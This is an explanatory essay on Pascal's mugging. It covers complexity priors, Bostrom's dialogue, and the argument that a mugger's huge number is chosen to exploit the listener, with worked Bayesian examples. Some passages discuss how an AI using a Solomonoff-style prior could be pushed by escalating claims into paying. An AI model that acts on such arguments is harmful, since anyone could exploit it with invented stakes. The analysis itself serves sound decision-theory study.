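# The adversarial-selection objection to paying Pascal's mugger

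## Pascal's mugging and why a simplicity prior does not stop it

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. A stranger asks you for a small sum of money and claims that an enormous amount of good or harm depends on your answer. You almost certainly do not believe the claim. But the stakes are so large that, even multiplied by a tiny probability that the claim is true, they far outweigh the money, so the usual theory of rational choice seems to require you to pay. Most people find that conclusion absurd, and philosophers and bloggers have disagreed since 2007 about which step of the argument to reject.

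The adversarial-selection objection is that a stranger's claim deserves extra disbelief if the stranger gains from your believing it and picked it for that purpose. Another, more obvious defence against the mugger is a general preference for simple hypotheses over complicated ones. That defence fails, and understanding why helps show what this objection would have to achieve.

The name refers to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, who argued that you should wager on God's existence because eternal life is worth infinitely more than anything you could lose. The mugging has the same structure, but with a finite reward instead of an infinite one.

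### Expected utility and the five-dollar threat

The problem arises from expected utility theory, according to which you should choose the act with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how preferable an outcome is. To get an act's expected utility, you multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the probability that the act leads to it, and add up the results.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker who wonders whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it keeps the walker dry but means carrying it, which has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. The rule has no cut-off below which a probability stops counting, so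 even a one-in-a-billion outcome determines the choice if its utility is large enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, used this feature to construct the mugging. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The threat supposes that our world is a computer simulation, the Matrix, and that the stranger has access to the machine that runs it.

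The arrows are the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 = 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the double arrow, so 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^...)), with 7,625,597,484,987 layers. A tower of only four layers already has more than three trillion digits. The mugger's number has one more arrow than 3^^^3, which is itself too large to write out with all of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

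### The complexity prior

The obvious answer to the mugger is that the story is extremely complicated and should therefore start with an extremely low probability. The probability you give a hypothesis before you look at the evidence is called a prior, and the complexity prior gives an exact rule for setting it. You write each hypothesis as a computer program that generates its predictions, then measure the program's length in bits. A program of *k* bits gets a weight of 2^−*k*, so each additional bit halves the probability. Ten additional bits divide it by 1,024, and twenty divide it by 1,048,576.

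*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, explains the halving by describing a universal computer, one that can run any program, whose input is a series of fair coin flips. The prior probability of some data is the chance that the computer's output begins with that data. The flips produce a particular program of *k* bits with probability 2^−*k*, so each extra bit halves the probability. Ray Solomonoff proposed this scheme in 1964, and Solomonoff induction is the standard formal version of the complexity prior.

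Not everyone accepts that Solomonoff induction vindicates Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations deserve preference. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that the method provably learns well because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very broad class, and doubts that the preference for simplicity adds anything. Program length, the method's measure of simplicity, also depends on the choice of programming language. For any two languages, the difference in length is at most a fixed amount, but there is no limit on how large that amount can be for different pairs of languages. Contriving a language in which 3^^^^3 takes an extremely long program would not stop the mugger for long, because any language that can express all programs has short programs for some gigantic numbers, and the mugger can name one of those.

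### How a short program outruns the prior

Suppose the mugger's story, without the number of lives, takes *m* bits. Those bits must describe the laws of the outer universe, the mugger's connection to it and the mugger's intention to act as stated. Yudkowsky granted that this takes far more bits than the English words suggest. Suppose the number of lives, N, takes another *k* bits. The prior is then 2^−(*m*+*k*), and the expected number of lives at stake is N × 2^−(*m*+*k*).

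If the mugger raises N from 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3, the *m* bits of machinery stay the same and the program grows only by the extra arrow. If that arrow takes five bits, the prior falls to a thirty-second of its former value, while N grows by a vastly larger factor. Because *m* is fixed, a few more arrows will increase N enough to offset the penalty from *m*, however large it is. Yudkowsky's example was a probability written as a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible is long, then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that probability removes only a few million digits from a number whose digit count is itself too long to write down, so the product is still, for all practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

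A familiar rebuttal to Pascal's original wager is that for every god who rewards belief, you can imagine another who punishes it. Because the rewards are all infinite, and so all the same size, you can argue that they cancel. A commenter under the 2007 post applied the same argument to the mugger, suggesting that refusing might save the people and paying might kill them. Another replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance would predict. That reply has force when the stakes are finite, because the two possibilities cancel only if their probabilities are exactly equal. Any difference between the probabilities, however slight, is multiplied by 3^^^^3 and settles the decision.

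Yudkowsky also considered lowering the probability of hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory, as well as those with long programs. This would stop the mugger, but he called it a hack because the same rule would favour the theory that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, which takes much less computation than real galaxies.

In the post, he worried about an artificial intelligence that reasons by some approximation of Solomonoff induction. A person would dismiss the mugger, but a program that multiplies utilities by the probabilities from such a prior would act on the product unless its designers had given it some reason not to.

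The difficulty arises even without a mugger. The St. Petersburg game, an older puzzle described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), shows a milder form of it. You flip a coin until it lands heads, and if that happens on flip *n* you win 2^*n* units of utility. Each possible ending contributes exactly 1 to the expected utility, so the sum is infinite. In this game the prizes grow only as fast as their probabilities shrink, whereas under a complexity prior they can grow faster.

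Peter de Blanc, a mathematician who had discussed a variant of the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, turned this into a theorem in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). The theorem concerns an agent that gives every computable hypothesis consistent with its data a positive probability, with a computable lower bound on those probabilities. If the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how good or bad things can get. The proof uses the largest output that any of the first *n* programs produces. As *n* grows, this output exceeds every computable function infinitely often, including the one that tracks how fast the probabilities can shrink. Infinitely many terms of the expected-utility sum therefore have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum does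 not converge.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly, and found that with an unbounded utility function the agent could not use expected utility to rank its policies. This version assumes that the agent cares only about its own perceptions, which de Blanc thought was perhaps the most questionable step. He saw a bounded utility function as the simplest remedy. Distrusting a speaker does not solve the problem, because these expected-utility sums do not involve a speaker.

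### Bostrom's dialogue

The puzzle reached academic philosophy through *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis*. A mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley, realizes he has forgotten his gun, and proposes a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will bring back double its contents tomorrow, or ten times as much. Pascal declines. The mugger asks how likely he is to keep his promise, and Pascal suggests 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers to bring back 2,000 times the wallet's contents.

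This first attempt fails because Pascal thinks repayment is less likely the more the mugger promises. He answers that 1 in 1,000 was his estimate for a return of 100 livres, and that he thinks it much less likely that the mugger would or could return 20,000.

The mugger changes his approach and says he has magical powers that can deliver any finite amount of utility. Pascal puts the chance of such powers at one in a quadrillion. The mugger then asks how probable it is that he both has the powers and will use them to keep any promise he might make that night, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger names the reward only after hearing this answer. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected gain is then 100 happy days, compared with the one he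 gives up. He has admitted that his utility function is unbounded and that he is not averse to risk, so he hands over the wallet.

The outcome depends on the order of events. In the first round, Pascal gave a probability for one promise and could revise it when the promise changed. In the second, he committed to one probability for all possible promises, and the mugger then chose a promise large enough to outweigh it.

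In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) did not think 1,000 quadrillion was large enough, because it is only a quintillion (10^18) and he would happily give odds worse than 1 in 10^18 that a random person controls the Matrix. A complexity prior can easily assign odds like that. The table gives the number of bits a hypothesis must contain for the prior to cancel the stakes, reducing the expected number of units at stake to about one.

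| Units at stake (N) | Bits needed to cancel N |
|---|---|
| A quintillion (10^18) | about 60 |
| A googol (10^100) | about 332 |
| A googolplex (10 to the power of a googol) | about 3.3 × 10^100 |

A full account of the mugger's powers could well take more than 332 bits to state. A simplicity prior would then give it a probability below one in a googol, so you could refuse even an offer of a googol lives. For an offer of a googolplex lives, the same defence would require the account to take more bits than the universe has atoms, which is not plausible.

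The line falls where it does because the prior shrinks exponentially with length. If the mugger spends *k* bits on spelling out N digit by digit, N can reach about 2^*k*, and the penalty of 2^−*k* cancels it. If the mugger spends those bits on an exponent instead, N can reach about 2^(2^*k*), and the same penalty barely touches it. Hence Yudkowsky's rule that it takes at least two exponentiations to outrun the prior. The criticism applies to Bostrom's figure more than to his plot: a mugger who can promise any finite amount, and who hears the probability first, can always go higher. (Yudkowsky's post also examines the leverage penalty, a proposal from the economist Robin Hanson to cut the prior in proportion to N.)

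### Evidence and the odds form of Bayes' rule

The mugger's words are also evidence about the hypothesis they bring to mind, and Bayes' rule governs how much evidence should change your beliefs. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. You multiply your prior odds by the likelihood ratio to get your new odds (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes' Theorem*, 2003). The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.

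Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, gives the numbers for a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3:1. After a positive result, the odds are 3:4, or a probability of about 43%. If the test also came back positive for 90% of the healthy, the ratio would be 1:1 and a positive result would not change the odds.

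Large likelihood ratios are less rare than they sound. A hypothesis that starts with a 20-bit penalty needs evidence of about a million to one to reach even odds, and *Pascal's Muggle* notes that you can get evidence that strong by flipping a coin twenty times and writing down the results. The exact sequence you recorded had less than a one-in-a-million chance before the flips, yet you are right to believe it occurred.

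The mugger's threat is evidence, just as a test result is. Its strength depends on how often people with the powers would make such a threat, compared with people who have no powers and want five dollars. The length of a program does not settle that comparison. If people without powers would make the threat as readily as people with them, it is no evidence that the mugger has powers. Yudkowsky came close to this point in 2007, when he was trying to work out why he would refuse to pay even though he could not fault the arithmetic. He wondered whether he was ignoring very small probabilities altogether, or whether the reason was something else: "Do I have an instinct to resist exploitation by arguments 'anyone could make'?" He did not pursue the question.

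## The argument that a mugger's claim is chosen to make you pay

Readers of the blog did pursue it. In the long comment thread under *Pascal’s Mugging*, several of them arrived at the same suspicion, that the mugger says 3^^^^3 because a number like that makes a certain kind of listener pay. None of them set the argument out in full. In premises, it goes like this:

1. The speaker gains if you believe the claim.
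2. Naming a larger number costs the speaker nothing.
3. So fake muggers, who can name any number they like, tend to name one large enough to overwhelm your doubts.
4. Genuine muggers name such numbers less often than fake ones do.
5. So hearing such a number should lower your odds that the mugger is genuine.

This drop in the odds is the selection discount. People who make the argument often leave out the fourth line, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

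### Testing the premises

A mugger gains from being believed. One commenter doubted that you can presume honesty, even between ordinary people, when the incentive to lie is so plain. This weakens the earlier reply that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance would predict. That may be true of people in general, but another commenter observed that a mugger whose story is false is not a random person, since he opened the conversation with an outrageous lie for profit.

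The incentive explains why there should be many fake muggers, but it does not distinguish them from genuine ones, since both want the five dollars. Some fakes are also deluded rather than dishonest. One commenter imagined a mugger who had made smaller threats before and had always kept his word. Another answered that, even then, a brain disease that causes compulsive lying would be a much more likely explanation than reality-breaking powers. A deluded mugger did not pick his number to get your money, so the argument about selection does not apply to him.

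Adding an arrow to 3^^^3 takes no effort, but it may make the mugger less credible. A commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as Clough said he would be worried if someone demanded $5,000 and threatened to kill one person. He would be very slightly less worried if the threat were to kill ten people, roughly ten times less worried if it were 1,000, and would ignore a threat to kill a million. A fake mugger facing Clough should therefore threaten one person. Raising the number strengthens the threat only if the listener's doubts grow more slowly than the number does, as they do under a complexity prior.

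Whether fake muggers tend to name overwhelming numbers depends on whom they think they are robbing. The premise that they do is plausible for the philosopher in Yudkowsky's post who tries the trick on an artificial intelligence as a joke. It is less plausible for ordinary fraudsters, who promise fortunes that their victims can imagine spending. A street mugger who mentions 3^^^^3 has very probably read about the puzzle.

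The premise about genuine muggers is the hardest to establish. One commenter thought that a being who could destroy vast populations would do better to exaggerate by a factor of ten or a hundred and ask for ten dollars instead of five. By the definitions used here, a mugger who exaggerates is a fake, because he lacks the power he claims. Another commenter replied that 3^^^3 is already as much as anyone needs, so a mugger who could kill that many people might as well tell the truth. If that is right, a genuine mugger with power over 3^^^^3 people would nearly always name that number. For genuine muggers as a group to name it rarely, either very few of them must have such power or those who have it must seldom mug anyone.

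### A worked example

Suppose that among strangers who stop you and claim powers from outside the Matrix, one is genuine for every million who are fake, so your prior odds of genuine to fake are 1 to 10^6. Genuine muggers name the huge number 1% of the time, because most of them have more modest powers, and fakes name it 50% of the time. Hearing the number multiplies your odds by the likelihood ratio of 0.01/0.5, or 1/50, which lowers them to 1 to 5×10^7.

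The next table keeps the prior odds at 1 to 10^6 and varies how often each group names the number.

| Genuine muggers who name it | Fake muggers who name it | Likelihood ratio | New odds of genuine to fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1/50 | 1 to 5×10^7 |
| 1% | 100% | 1/100 | 1 to 10^8 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 to 10^6 |
| 100% | 50% | 2 | 1 to 5×10^5 |
| 0.0001% | 50% | 1/500,000 | 1 to 5×10^11 |

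Fake muggers can name the number at most 100% of the time, and going from 50% to 100% only halves the odds that a mugger who names it is genuine. A much larger discount has to come from the behaviour of genuine muggers, which nobody has observed.

A fiftyfold discount is useful against moderate claims. If you would pay whenever the expected number of lives at stake was at least one, the discount raises the smallest threat you would pay to avert from a million lives to about 50 million. But a claim of a quintillion lives still leaves 20 billion expected lives at stake after the discount. Under the complexity prior, a factor of 50 corresponds to about 5.6 bits, which is roughly the number of bits needed to add one more arrow to the mugger's number.

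In this example, before the stranger named a number, the probability that he was genuine and had the huge number of lives in his power was one in a million times 1%, or 1 in 100 million. After he names it, the probability is 2 in 100 million. You now trust the stranger much less, but his specific claim is twice as probable because you have ruled out all the other numbers he might have named. Under Bayes' rule, evidence can multiply the probability of a hypothesis by at most one divided by the probability of the evidence. You had a 50% chance of hearing this number, so the limit here is two.

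### A fixed discount, a growing one and a reversal

Defenders of the objection disagree about how much it lowers the probability of the mugger's claim. In the most modest version, any overwhelming number N lowers the odds that the claim is true by the same factor. In a stronger version, the discount grows with N, and if it grows at least as fast as N, a larger N no longer strengthens the case for paying. In the boldest version, the claim is less probable than it would have been if nobody had made it.

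The modest version follows from a commenter's point that a number as simple to describe as 3^^^^3 is a likely choice for a "philosopher out for a fast buck", so its simplicity is evidence for a liar as well as for a real torturer. The relevant probability is the one you get after taking both possibilities into account.

Suppose the genuine mugger's story takes *m* bits without the number, the liar's story takes *l* bits without it, and the number adds *k* bits to either story. The odds of genuine to fake are then 2^−(*m*+*k*) divided by 2^−(*l*+*k*). The *k* cancels, leaving 2^−(*m*−*l*), so the odds don't depend on the number. If the genuine story is 20 bits longer than the liar's, the odds are about one in a million for both 3^^^3 and 3^^^^3. The commenter did not claim to have shown that refusing is right. He accepted that an artificial intelligence ought to pay if it took all this into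 account and still computed a high expected utility for paying.

A commenter called Polymeron proposed that suspicion of the mugger rises faster than the claimed stakes. Polymeron granted that if muggers' reasons for what they said were unconnected with how you make decisions, you should do the multiplication and pay when it favours paying. But a real mugger may know or guess your method, so you should ask "why did the mugger choose the number 3^^^3 and not 1967?" A choice of 4^^^4 would be more suspicious still. Polymeron asked for criticism of this conjecture and suggested testing it by presenting an artificial intelligence with larger and larger claims to see whether the expected utility of paying eventually falls.

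HopeFox, another commenter, imagined being besieged by muggers in the street, by post and in pop-up windows, so that the chance of receiving a threat in any minute was 0.5. Let *x* be the chance per minute of a genuine threat. When a threat arrives, it is genuine with probability *x*/(0.5 + *x*), or about 2*x*. The fakes make a genuine threat harder to identify, but they cannot make it less likely to occur. The doubling in the worked example comes from the same calculation.

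Polymeron then considered genuine muggers. Someone who can torture 3^^^3 people from beyond the Matrix could presumably make money out of nothing, or create a person certain to give in. Such a being might also be testing you, and might punish you for paying. HopeFox found this persuasive and formalized it. Let *f*(N) be the chance that someone is able to kill N people at will, and *g*(N) the chance that a being so powerful would make the threat for five dollars. The expected number of lives then depends on N × *f*(N) × *g*(N), and the mugger's argument fails if this product shrinks towards zero as N grows. HopeFox expected *g*(N) to fall roughly in proportion to 1/N, because a more powerful being is less likely to make so petty a threat. This is an intuition about the motives of beings we have no experience of, and it is unclear whether it justifies so steep a fall.

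Clough had also thought that a threat's credibility falls faster than its size increases. Yudkowsky objected that events do not become less probable because they would be worse. Nuclear physicists once had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and they could not have skipped the calculation just because so many people would die. This example does not count against the selection discount, because a speaker's choice of number can be evidence of an attempt to deceive, while nobody chose how many people a burning atmosphere would kill.

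In the boldest version, which also appeared early in the thread, one commenter reasoned that a mugger with such powers would probably put them to better use, so the threat is evidence against its own truth. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, make the same point with Bayes' rule. They compare the probability that someone with superpowers would try to mug Pascal with the probability that someone without them would. They think the first is intuitively much lower, because someone with superpowers would hardly need a wallet, so the attempt is evidence that the mugger has none. One contributor to the forum discussion *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* disagreed, arguing that the threat makes an already enormous expected loss larger.

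The disagreement is partly about which hypothesis the evidence bears on. A being with superpowers may exist and never ask you for anything, so a request can easily make it less likely that this stranger is such a being. A request can less easily count against the claim that the stranger will reward you for granting it, because a being who makes such bargains has to propose them. This is why the claim gained probability in the worked example. The request would lower the probability of the claim only if beings with the power to keep unannounced bargains made them so often that silence would have been better evidence for the claim.

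A four-step argument on the discussion forum LessWrong is meant to show a reversal of this kind from the size of the threatened harm. According to the argument, the greater the harm a mugger threatens, the more likely it is that he is trying to name a bigger threat than any rival would. As the harm grows, the probability that he is doing this approaches one. As that probability approaches one, the probability that his claim is true approaches zero. Eventually, paying becomes more likely to cause the disaster than refusing is.

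In the argument's example, a computer prints 3^3^3... for a decade, and someone hands you the resulting book as a count of threatened victims. You should then think that outcome less probable than if you had never seen the book, because a failed search for evidence is itself evidence. The mugger has prompted you to look for support for his claim, and all you have found is a speaker with an interest in deceiving you. This last step needs further support, because distrusting a liar is not by itself a reason to believe the opposite of what he says.

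### Putting the suspicion into a prior

All of these arguments start with an ordinary prior and then treat the mugger's words as evidence. *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior*, a short forum post, suggests dealing with the adversary earlier, in the prior itself. The post compares an honest long shot, such as a lottery ticket, with an advance-fee scam, in which a supposed Nigerian prince asks for a little money now in return for a fortune later. Most people are fairly good at telling these apart, and the post asks what a formal version of that skill would look like. It proposes three conditions:

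- When nobody is trying to exploit you, the prior is the same as Solomonoff's.
- An attack by an adversary less intelligent than you incurs a severe penalty, which increases with the difference in intelligence.
- An attack by a vastly more intelligent adversary looks the same as no attack at all.

The last condition amounts to a concession that a clever enough mugger will take your money without your realizing what happened. The conditions make the penalty depend on the mugger's intelligence relative to yours, but none of them involves N, so a prior could satisfy all three and still give only a fixed discount.

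One reply to the post proposed a prior in which the probability of a bet worth X is O(1/X), meaning that for large X it is at most some constant times 1/X. If X is the payoff, the expected gain can't exceed that constant, however much the mugger promises. This growing discount works by construction, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone is trying to exploit you. It cuts the probability of an honest bet with a large payoff as much as that of a scam, so it fails the post's first condition.

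Another reply held that no special prior is needed. Solomonoff's prior already includes hypotheses about adversaries, including liars who choose numbers to suit their victims, and these are weighed against the evidence like any others. On this view, the real problem is that no program can compute the prior, so people have to rely on cruder rules and on social institutions. Society deals harshly with anyone who demands money and claims to have a device that will otherwise kill a great many people, whether or not the threat is credible.

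This second reply fits the rest of the argument better. The selection discount comes from facts about who says what, so it belongs in the likelihood ratio. If you first adjusted the prior for dishonest speakers and then updated on what they said, you would count their dishonesty twice.

### Must an earlier probability survive the promise?

In Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger gets Pascal to state a probability before revealing the reward. If the promise is itself evidence, Pascal may not have to stand by that figure once he hears it. Hiller and Hasan rewrite the dialogue from this point. Their Pascal worries that after he gives a probability, he will hear of a reward so incredible that he thinks the true figure is lower. The mugger agrees that Pascal could reasonably revise it, since the content of the promise is new information. Pascal still refuses to give odds in advance, because in a game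 of naming the higher number, whoever goes second always wins.

Pascal may revise his estimate after hearing the promise, but only within limits. His probability beforehand must equal the average of the probabilities he would hold after each possible promise, weighted by how likely he thinks each promise is. Suppose he gives the mugger a chance of one in 10 quadrillion and thinks a modest promise and an extravagant one equally likely. He can drop to one in a quintillion on hearing the extravagant promise, but only if the modest one would have raised his estimate to nearly two in 10 quadrillion. At one in a quintillion, the 1,000 quadrillion happy days on offer are worth one day, which is what the wallet is worth to him. If he had been certain that the promise would be extravagant, hearing it should not change his estimate. A careful Pascal therefore includes his suspicion in his first estimate.

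The mugger in Hiller and Hasan next asks Pascal for a probability for every possible promise. Pascal gives a promise of *x* days of bliss a probability of 1/(10^6 × (*x* + 1,000)). This is about one in a billion for a single day, and it falls fast enough to keep the expected gain from any promise below a millionth of a day. The mugger then introduces his Boss, who has arranged for 2^*x* colleagues to make the same promise silently. Pascal thinks the chance of hearing a promise of *x* days is 1/2^*x*, and he finds his expected gain by adding up the contributions of all the promises he might hear. The colleagues cancel the 1/2^*x*, so the contributions approach a millionth of a day as *x* grows instead of shrinking to zero, and their sum is infinite. Dividing it by 1,000 quadrillion, to allow for how mad the story sounds, does not make it finite.

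Pascal can avoid paying by using a steeper function with 2^*x* in the denominator, but the mugger calls this ad hoc, and Pascal admits that his only reason for it is wanting to keep his wallet. The selection argument partly justifies the steeper function. The mugger brought in the Boss only after hearing Pascal's first function, and designed the offer to defeat it. This is good evidence that the offer depends on Pascal's method and not on what the Boss can deliver, but it doesn't determine how steep the new function should be.

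Hiller and Hasan rely mainly on a different defence, which they call "many muggers". In it, a Stranger suggests that one of the mugger's companions might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing to pay. The mugger has mentioned the remote rewards for paying but not the equally remote rewards for refusing. The Stranger argues that neither set of rewards has the greater expected value from Pascal's perspective, so he can ignore both.

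As in the older cancelling argument, even a slight difference between the two sides decides the matter once it is multiplied by the stakes. The mugger's word is the obvious source of such a difference, which is why the argument about evidence matters to Hiller and Hasan. If his request is no evidence that he can deliver, it gives Pascal no reason to expect more from paying than from walking away. If it counted even slightly against the bargain, the same multiplication would favour refusal by an enormous margin.

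## Whether suspicion can keep pace with the size of the claim

A mugger who keeps adding arrows to N can eventually outweigh any fixed discount, so suspicion justifies keeping your five dollars only if it grows at least as fast as N. Late in the thread under *Pascal's Mugging*, two commenters disagreed about whether it does. One argued that bigger numbers are more useful to liars, because they work better on a listener who multiplies probability by stakes, so every increase in N also makes the claim less credible. The other accepted that there was some such effect but was practically certain that it was too small to keep up with N. HopeFox's imaginary siege shows why the second commenter was right about liars.

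### How far fake muggers can lower the odds

HopeFox assumed a fake threat in half of all minutes and a tiny chance *x* of a genuine one, which put the probability that a threat is genuine at about 2*x*. If a fake arrived every minute, that probability would be *x*/(1 + *x*), or about *x*, so more frequent fakes can reduce HopeFox's figure by only about half.

The same limit applies to any claim. The probability that a mugger is genuine, given his claim, equals the probability that he is genuine and makes the claim, divided by the probability that he makes it at all. Liars' habits affect only the divisor, which can't be more than 1, so the result is never lower than the probability that he is genuine and makes the claim. This is why the odds in the earlier example stop at 1 to 10^8 even if every fake names the huge number.

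This limit still applies when there are many fakes. If a thousand of them accost you every minute, each demand has only about an *x*/1,000 chance of being genuine, but the chance that a genuine mugger is somewhere in the crowd is still *x*. You can cover that chance by paying everyone, which costs $5,000 a minute instead of $5. Fakes can make this expensive, but the expense is finite for any given crowd, and the genuine mugger can make N as large as he likes.

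The discount can therefore keep pace with N only if genuine muggers make the claim less and less often as N grows.

### What a being with such powers would want with five dollars

Polymeron answered HopeFox that they would, because someone with such powers doesn't need your money. Another commenter called this the "What does God need with a starship?" problem, after a question Captain Kirk asks in a *Star Trek* film. Polymeron thought that each increase in N requires further assumptions to explain why someone so powerful would demand so little. He expected the value of paying to drop below zero fairly early and to level off at a loss of five dollars. HopeFox was persuaded. The argument then depends entirely on *g*(N), the chance that a being with power over N people would make so petty a threat.

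A later commenter applied the same reasoning to money. A man who goes to great lengths to make a nickel is probably not Warren Buffett, and the larger the fortune you imagine for him, the less likely he is to have it. The commenter admitted that this argument was very hard to formalize.

The argument works well for people, whose motives we know something about. But to stop the mugger, *g*(N) must fall at least roughly in proportion to 1/N, and keep falling at that rate for numbers like 3^^^^3. A complexity prior does not make it fall that fast. Suppose a full description of the being's character, including its interest in five dollars and its habit of carrying out its threats, takes 200 bits. That divides the probability by 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60, which is more than enough to make a threat to a quintillion people negligible. But the character takes the same 200 bits to describe whether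 the being has power over 3^^^3 people or 3^^^^3, so this reduction in probability does not grow with N.

For *g*(N) to fall as fast as 1/N, the description of the being's pettiness would have to lengthen as N grew. It would need about 332 bits for a googol lives, and for 3^^^3 lives the number of bits would be roughly a tower of threes one layer shorter than 3^^^3.

A commenter under *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* told a story that makes the same point. Suppose a universe's laws allow hypercomputers, machines more powerful than any ordinary computer could be. An inhabitant builds one, simulates a world on it and then, for fun, contacts someone inside and threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is paid five dollars. Each step is unlikely, but the probability of all of them together is still far larger than 1/3^^^^3. The inhabitant doesn't want the money, and neither does the mugger in *Pascal's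 Muggle*, who wants a video of your decision to show at a conference on decision theory. Polymeron's argument works best against greedy muggers, but a short program could also give muggers other motives.

Someone who rejects the complexity prior can let *g*(N) fall as steeply as they like. But they need a reason for that steepness other than wanting to avoid paying five dollars, and intuitions about Warren Buffett do not extend to numbers this large.

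### Why adding up to one is not enough

*Pascal's mugging and Bayes* tries to derive the required fall from the rules of probability alone. Let *f*(N) now be the probability that paying saves exactly N people. The post assumes, as reasonable, that *f*(N) shrinks steadily as N grows. Because the probabilities of all values of N must add up to no more than 1, the post concludes that *f*(N) must fall faster than 1/N.

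If the probability *f*(N) shrinks steadily as N grows, it must shrink faster than 1/N. Every number between N/2 and N has a probability of at least *f*(N), so together those numbers have a probability of at least about N/2 × *f*(N). If all the probabilities add up to a finite total, the combined probability of numbers that large must approach zero as N grows, so N × *f*(N) must approach zero too. A claim of 3^^^3 lives would then have a probability far below 1/3^^^3.

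But a probability distribution doesn't have to shrink steadily. A commenter under *Pascal's Mugging* offered one that assigns a probability of 1/2^*n* to the number written with *n* arrows between two threes, and zero to every other number. These probabilities (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) add up to 1.

| Arrows | Lives at stake | Probability | Expected lives at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1/2 | 13.5 |
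| 2 | 7,625,597,484,987 | 1/4 | about 1.9 trillion |
| 3 | 3^^^3 | 1/8 | 3^^^3 divided by 8 |
| 4 | 3^^^^3 | 1/16 | 3^^^^3 divided by 16 |

A complexity prior behaves similarly, because it gives numbers with short descriptions much more probability than most numbers near them. One commenter defended this by asking whether a big business is more likely to sell for $1,000,000,000 or for $945,234,567. The post's writer replied that people round prices, which makes a round price more likely than the prices near it, but that a business's actual value is no more likely to be round. The writer argued that the number of people suffering in a universe would likewise look random, and that you could find it only by running the universe and counting. This is a fair point about unplanned suffering, but it has less force against a mugger, who decides how many people to kill and can choose a round number.

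The writer also objected that, unless the probability falls steadily as the number of victims grows, a mugger could sometimes make his claim more credible by adding one more victim. This problem disappears if the mugger means "at least N people", since the probability of at least N can never rise as N grows. But it may fall very slowly. In the table, the probability that at least 3^^^3 lives are at stake is 1/4.

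The commenter who thought suspicion could keep pace also suggested that genuine muggers must have some most likely number, and that a fake who keeps adding arrows will eventually pass it. The fake will pass it, but that doesn't help much, because in the table the most likely number is 27 and each arrow after that only halves the probability.

### Whether paying might cause the harm

All these arguments are meant to show that the expected benefit of paying is small, while the reversal would make it negative. Polymeron had already imagined a mugger who punishes people for paying. Another commenter said that if he ever became a god, he would be tempted to demand five dollars from people under threat of torture, then torture only those who paid.

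Your decision depends on *G* − *R*, where *G* is the probability that refusing causes the harm and *R* is the probability that paying causes it. Several people in the 2007 discussion thought the difference was zero. One of them, Tom McCabe, said that typing QWERTYUIOP might conceivably doom a vast population but might just as well save one, so he saw no reason to avoid typing it. Yudkowsky replied that these are different scenarios, and that there is no reason a machine computing their probabilities would get the same value for both. To cancel, *G* and *R* would have to agree to within about 1/3^^^^3.

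He also pointed out that a negative difference is no better than a positive one. An agent that thought paying was slightly more dangerous than refusing would keep its five dollars, but it would also sacrifice the Earth to avoid paying.

Suspicion does not determine whether *G* or *R* is larger. If you distrust the mugger completely, they only return to what they were before he spoke. To reverse their order, you would need evidence that he tends to do the opposite of what he says. One commenter compared him to a person with a reputation for sarcasm, whose promise to do something makes it less likely. But you learn that someone is sarcastic from experience with them, and nobody has any experience with Matrix Lords, Yudkowsky's term for people with the mugger's powers.

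With ordinary robbers, experience favours *G*. It is sensible to hand your wallet to a man with a gun, even though he might be planning to shoot only people who do. Someone in another forum discussion argued that the same holds for stranger weapons. If the robber says he has a black hole generator, you should doubt that it works but still think harm more likely if you refuse than if you pay. For a Matrix Lord, that difference in likelihood could be very small, but with 3^^^^3 lives at stake it would still be enough to favour paying.

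Another forum commenter pointed out that a tiny shift in probability can settle your choice only if *G* and *R* already differed by less than that shift. A contributor to the *Pascal's Mugging* thread argued that a sufficiently powerful AI would have worked out the value of paying muggers, and of every other ritual, long before it met a mugger. It would already be "religious" or not, and one more mugging would be unlikely to convert it. This makes the mugger's speech less important, but the choice then depends on an imbalance that no human could calculate.

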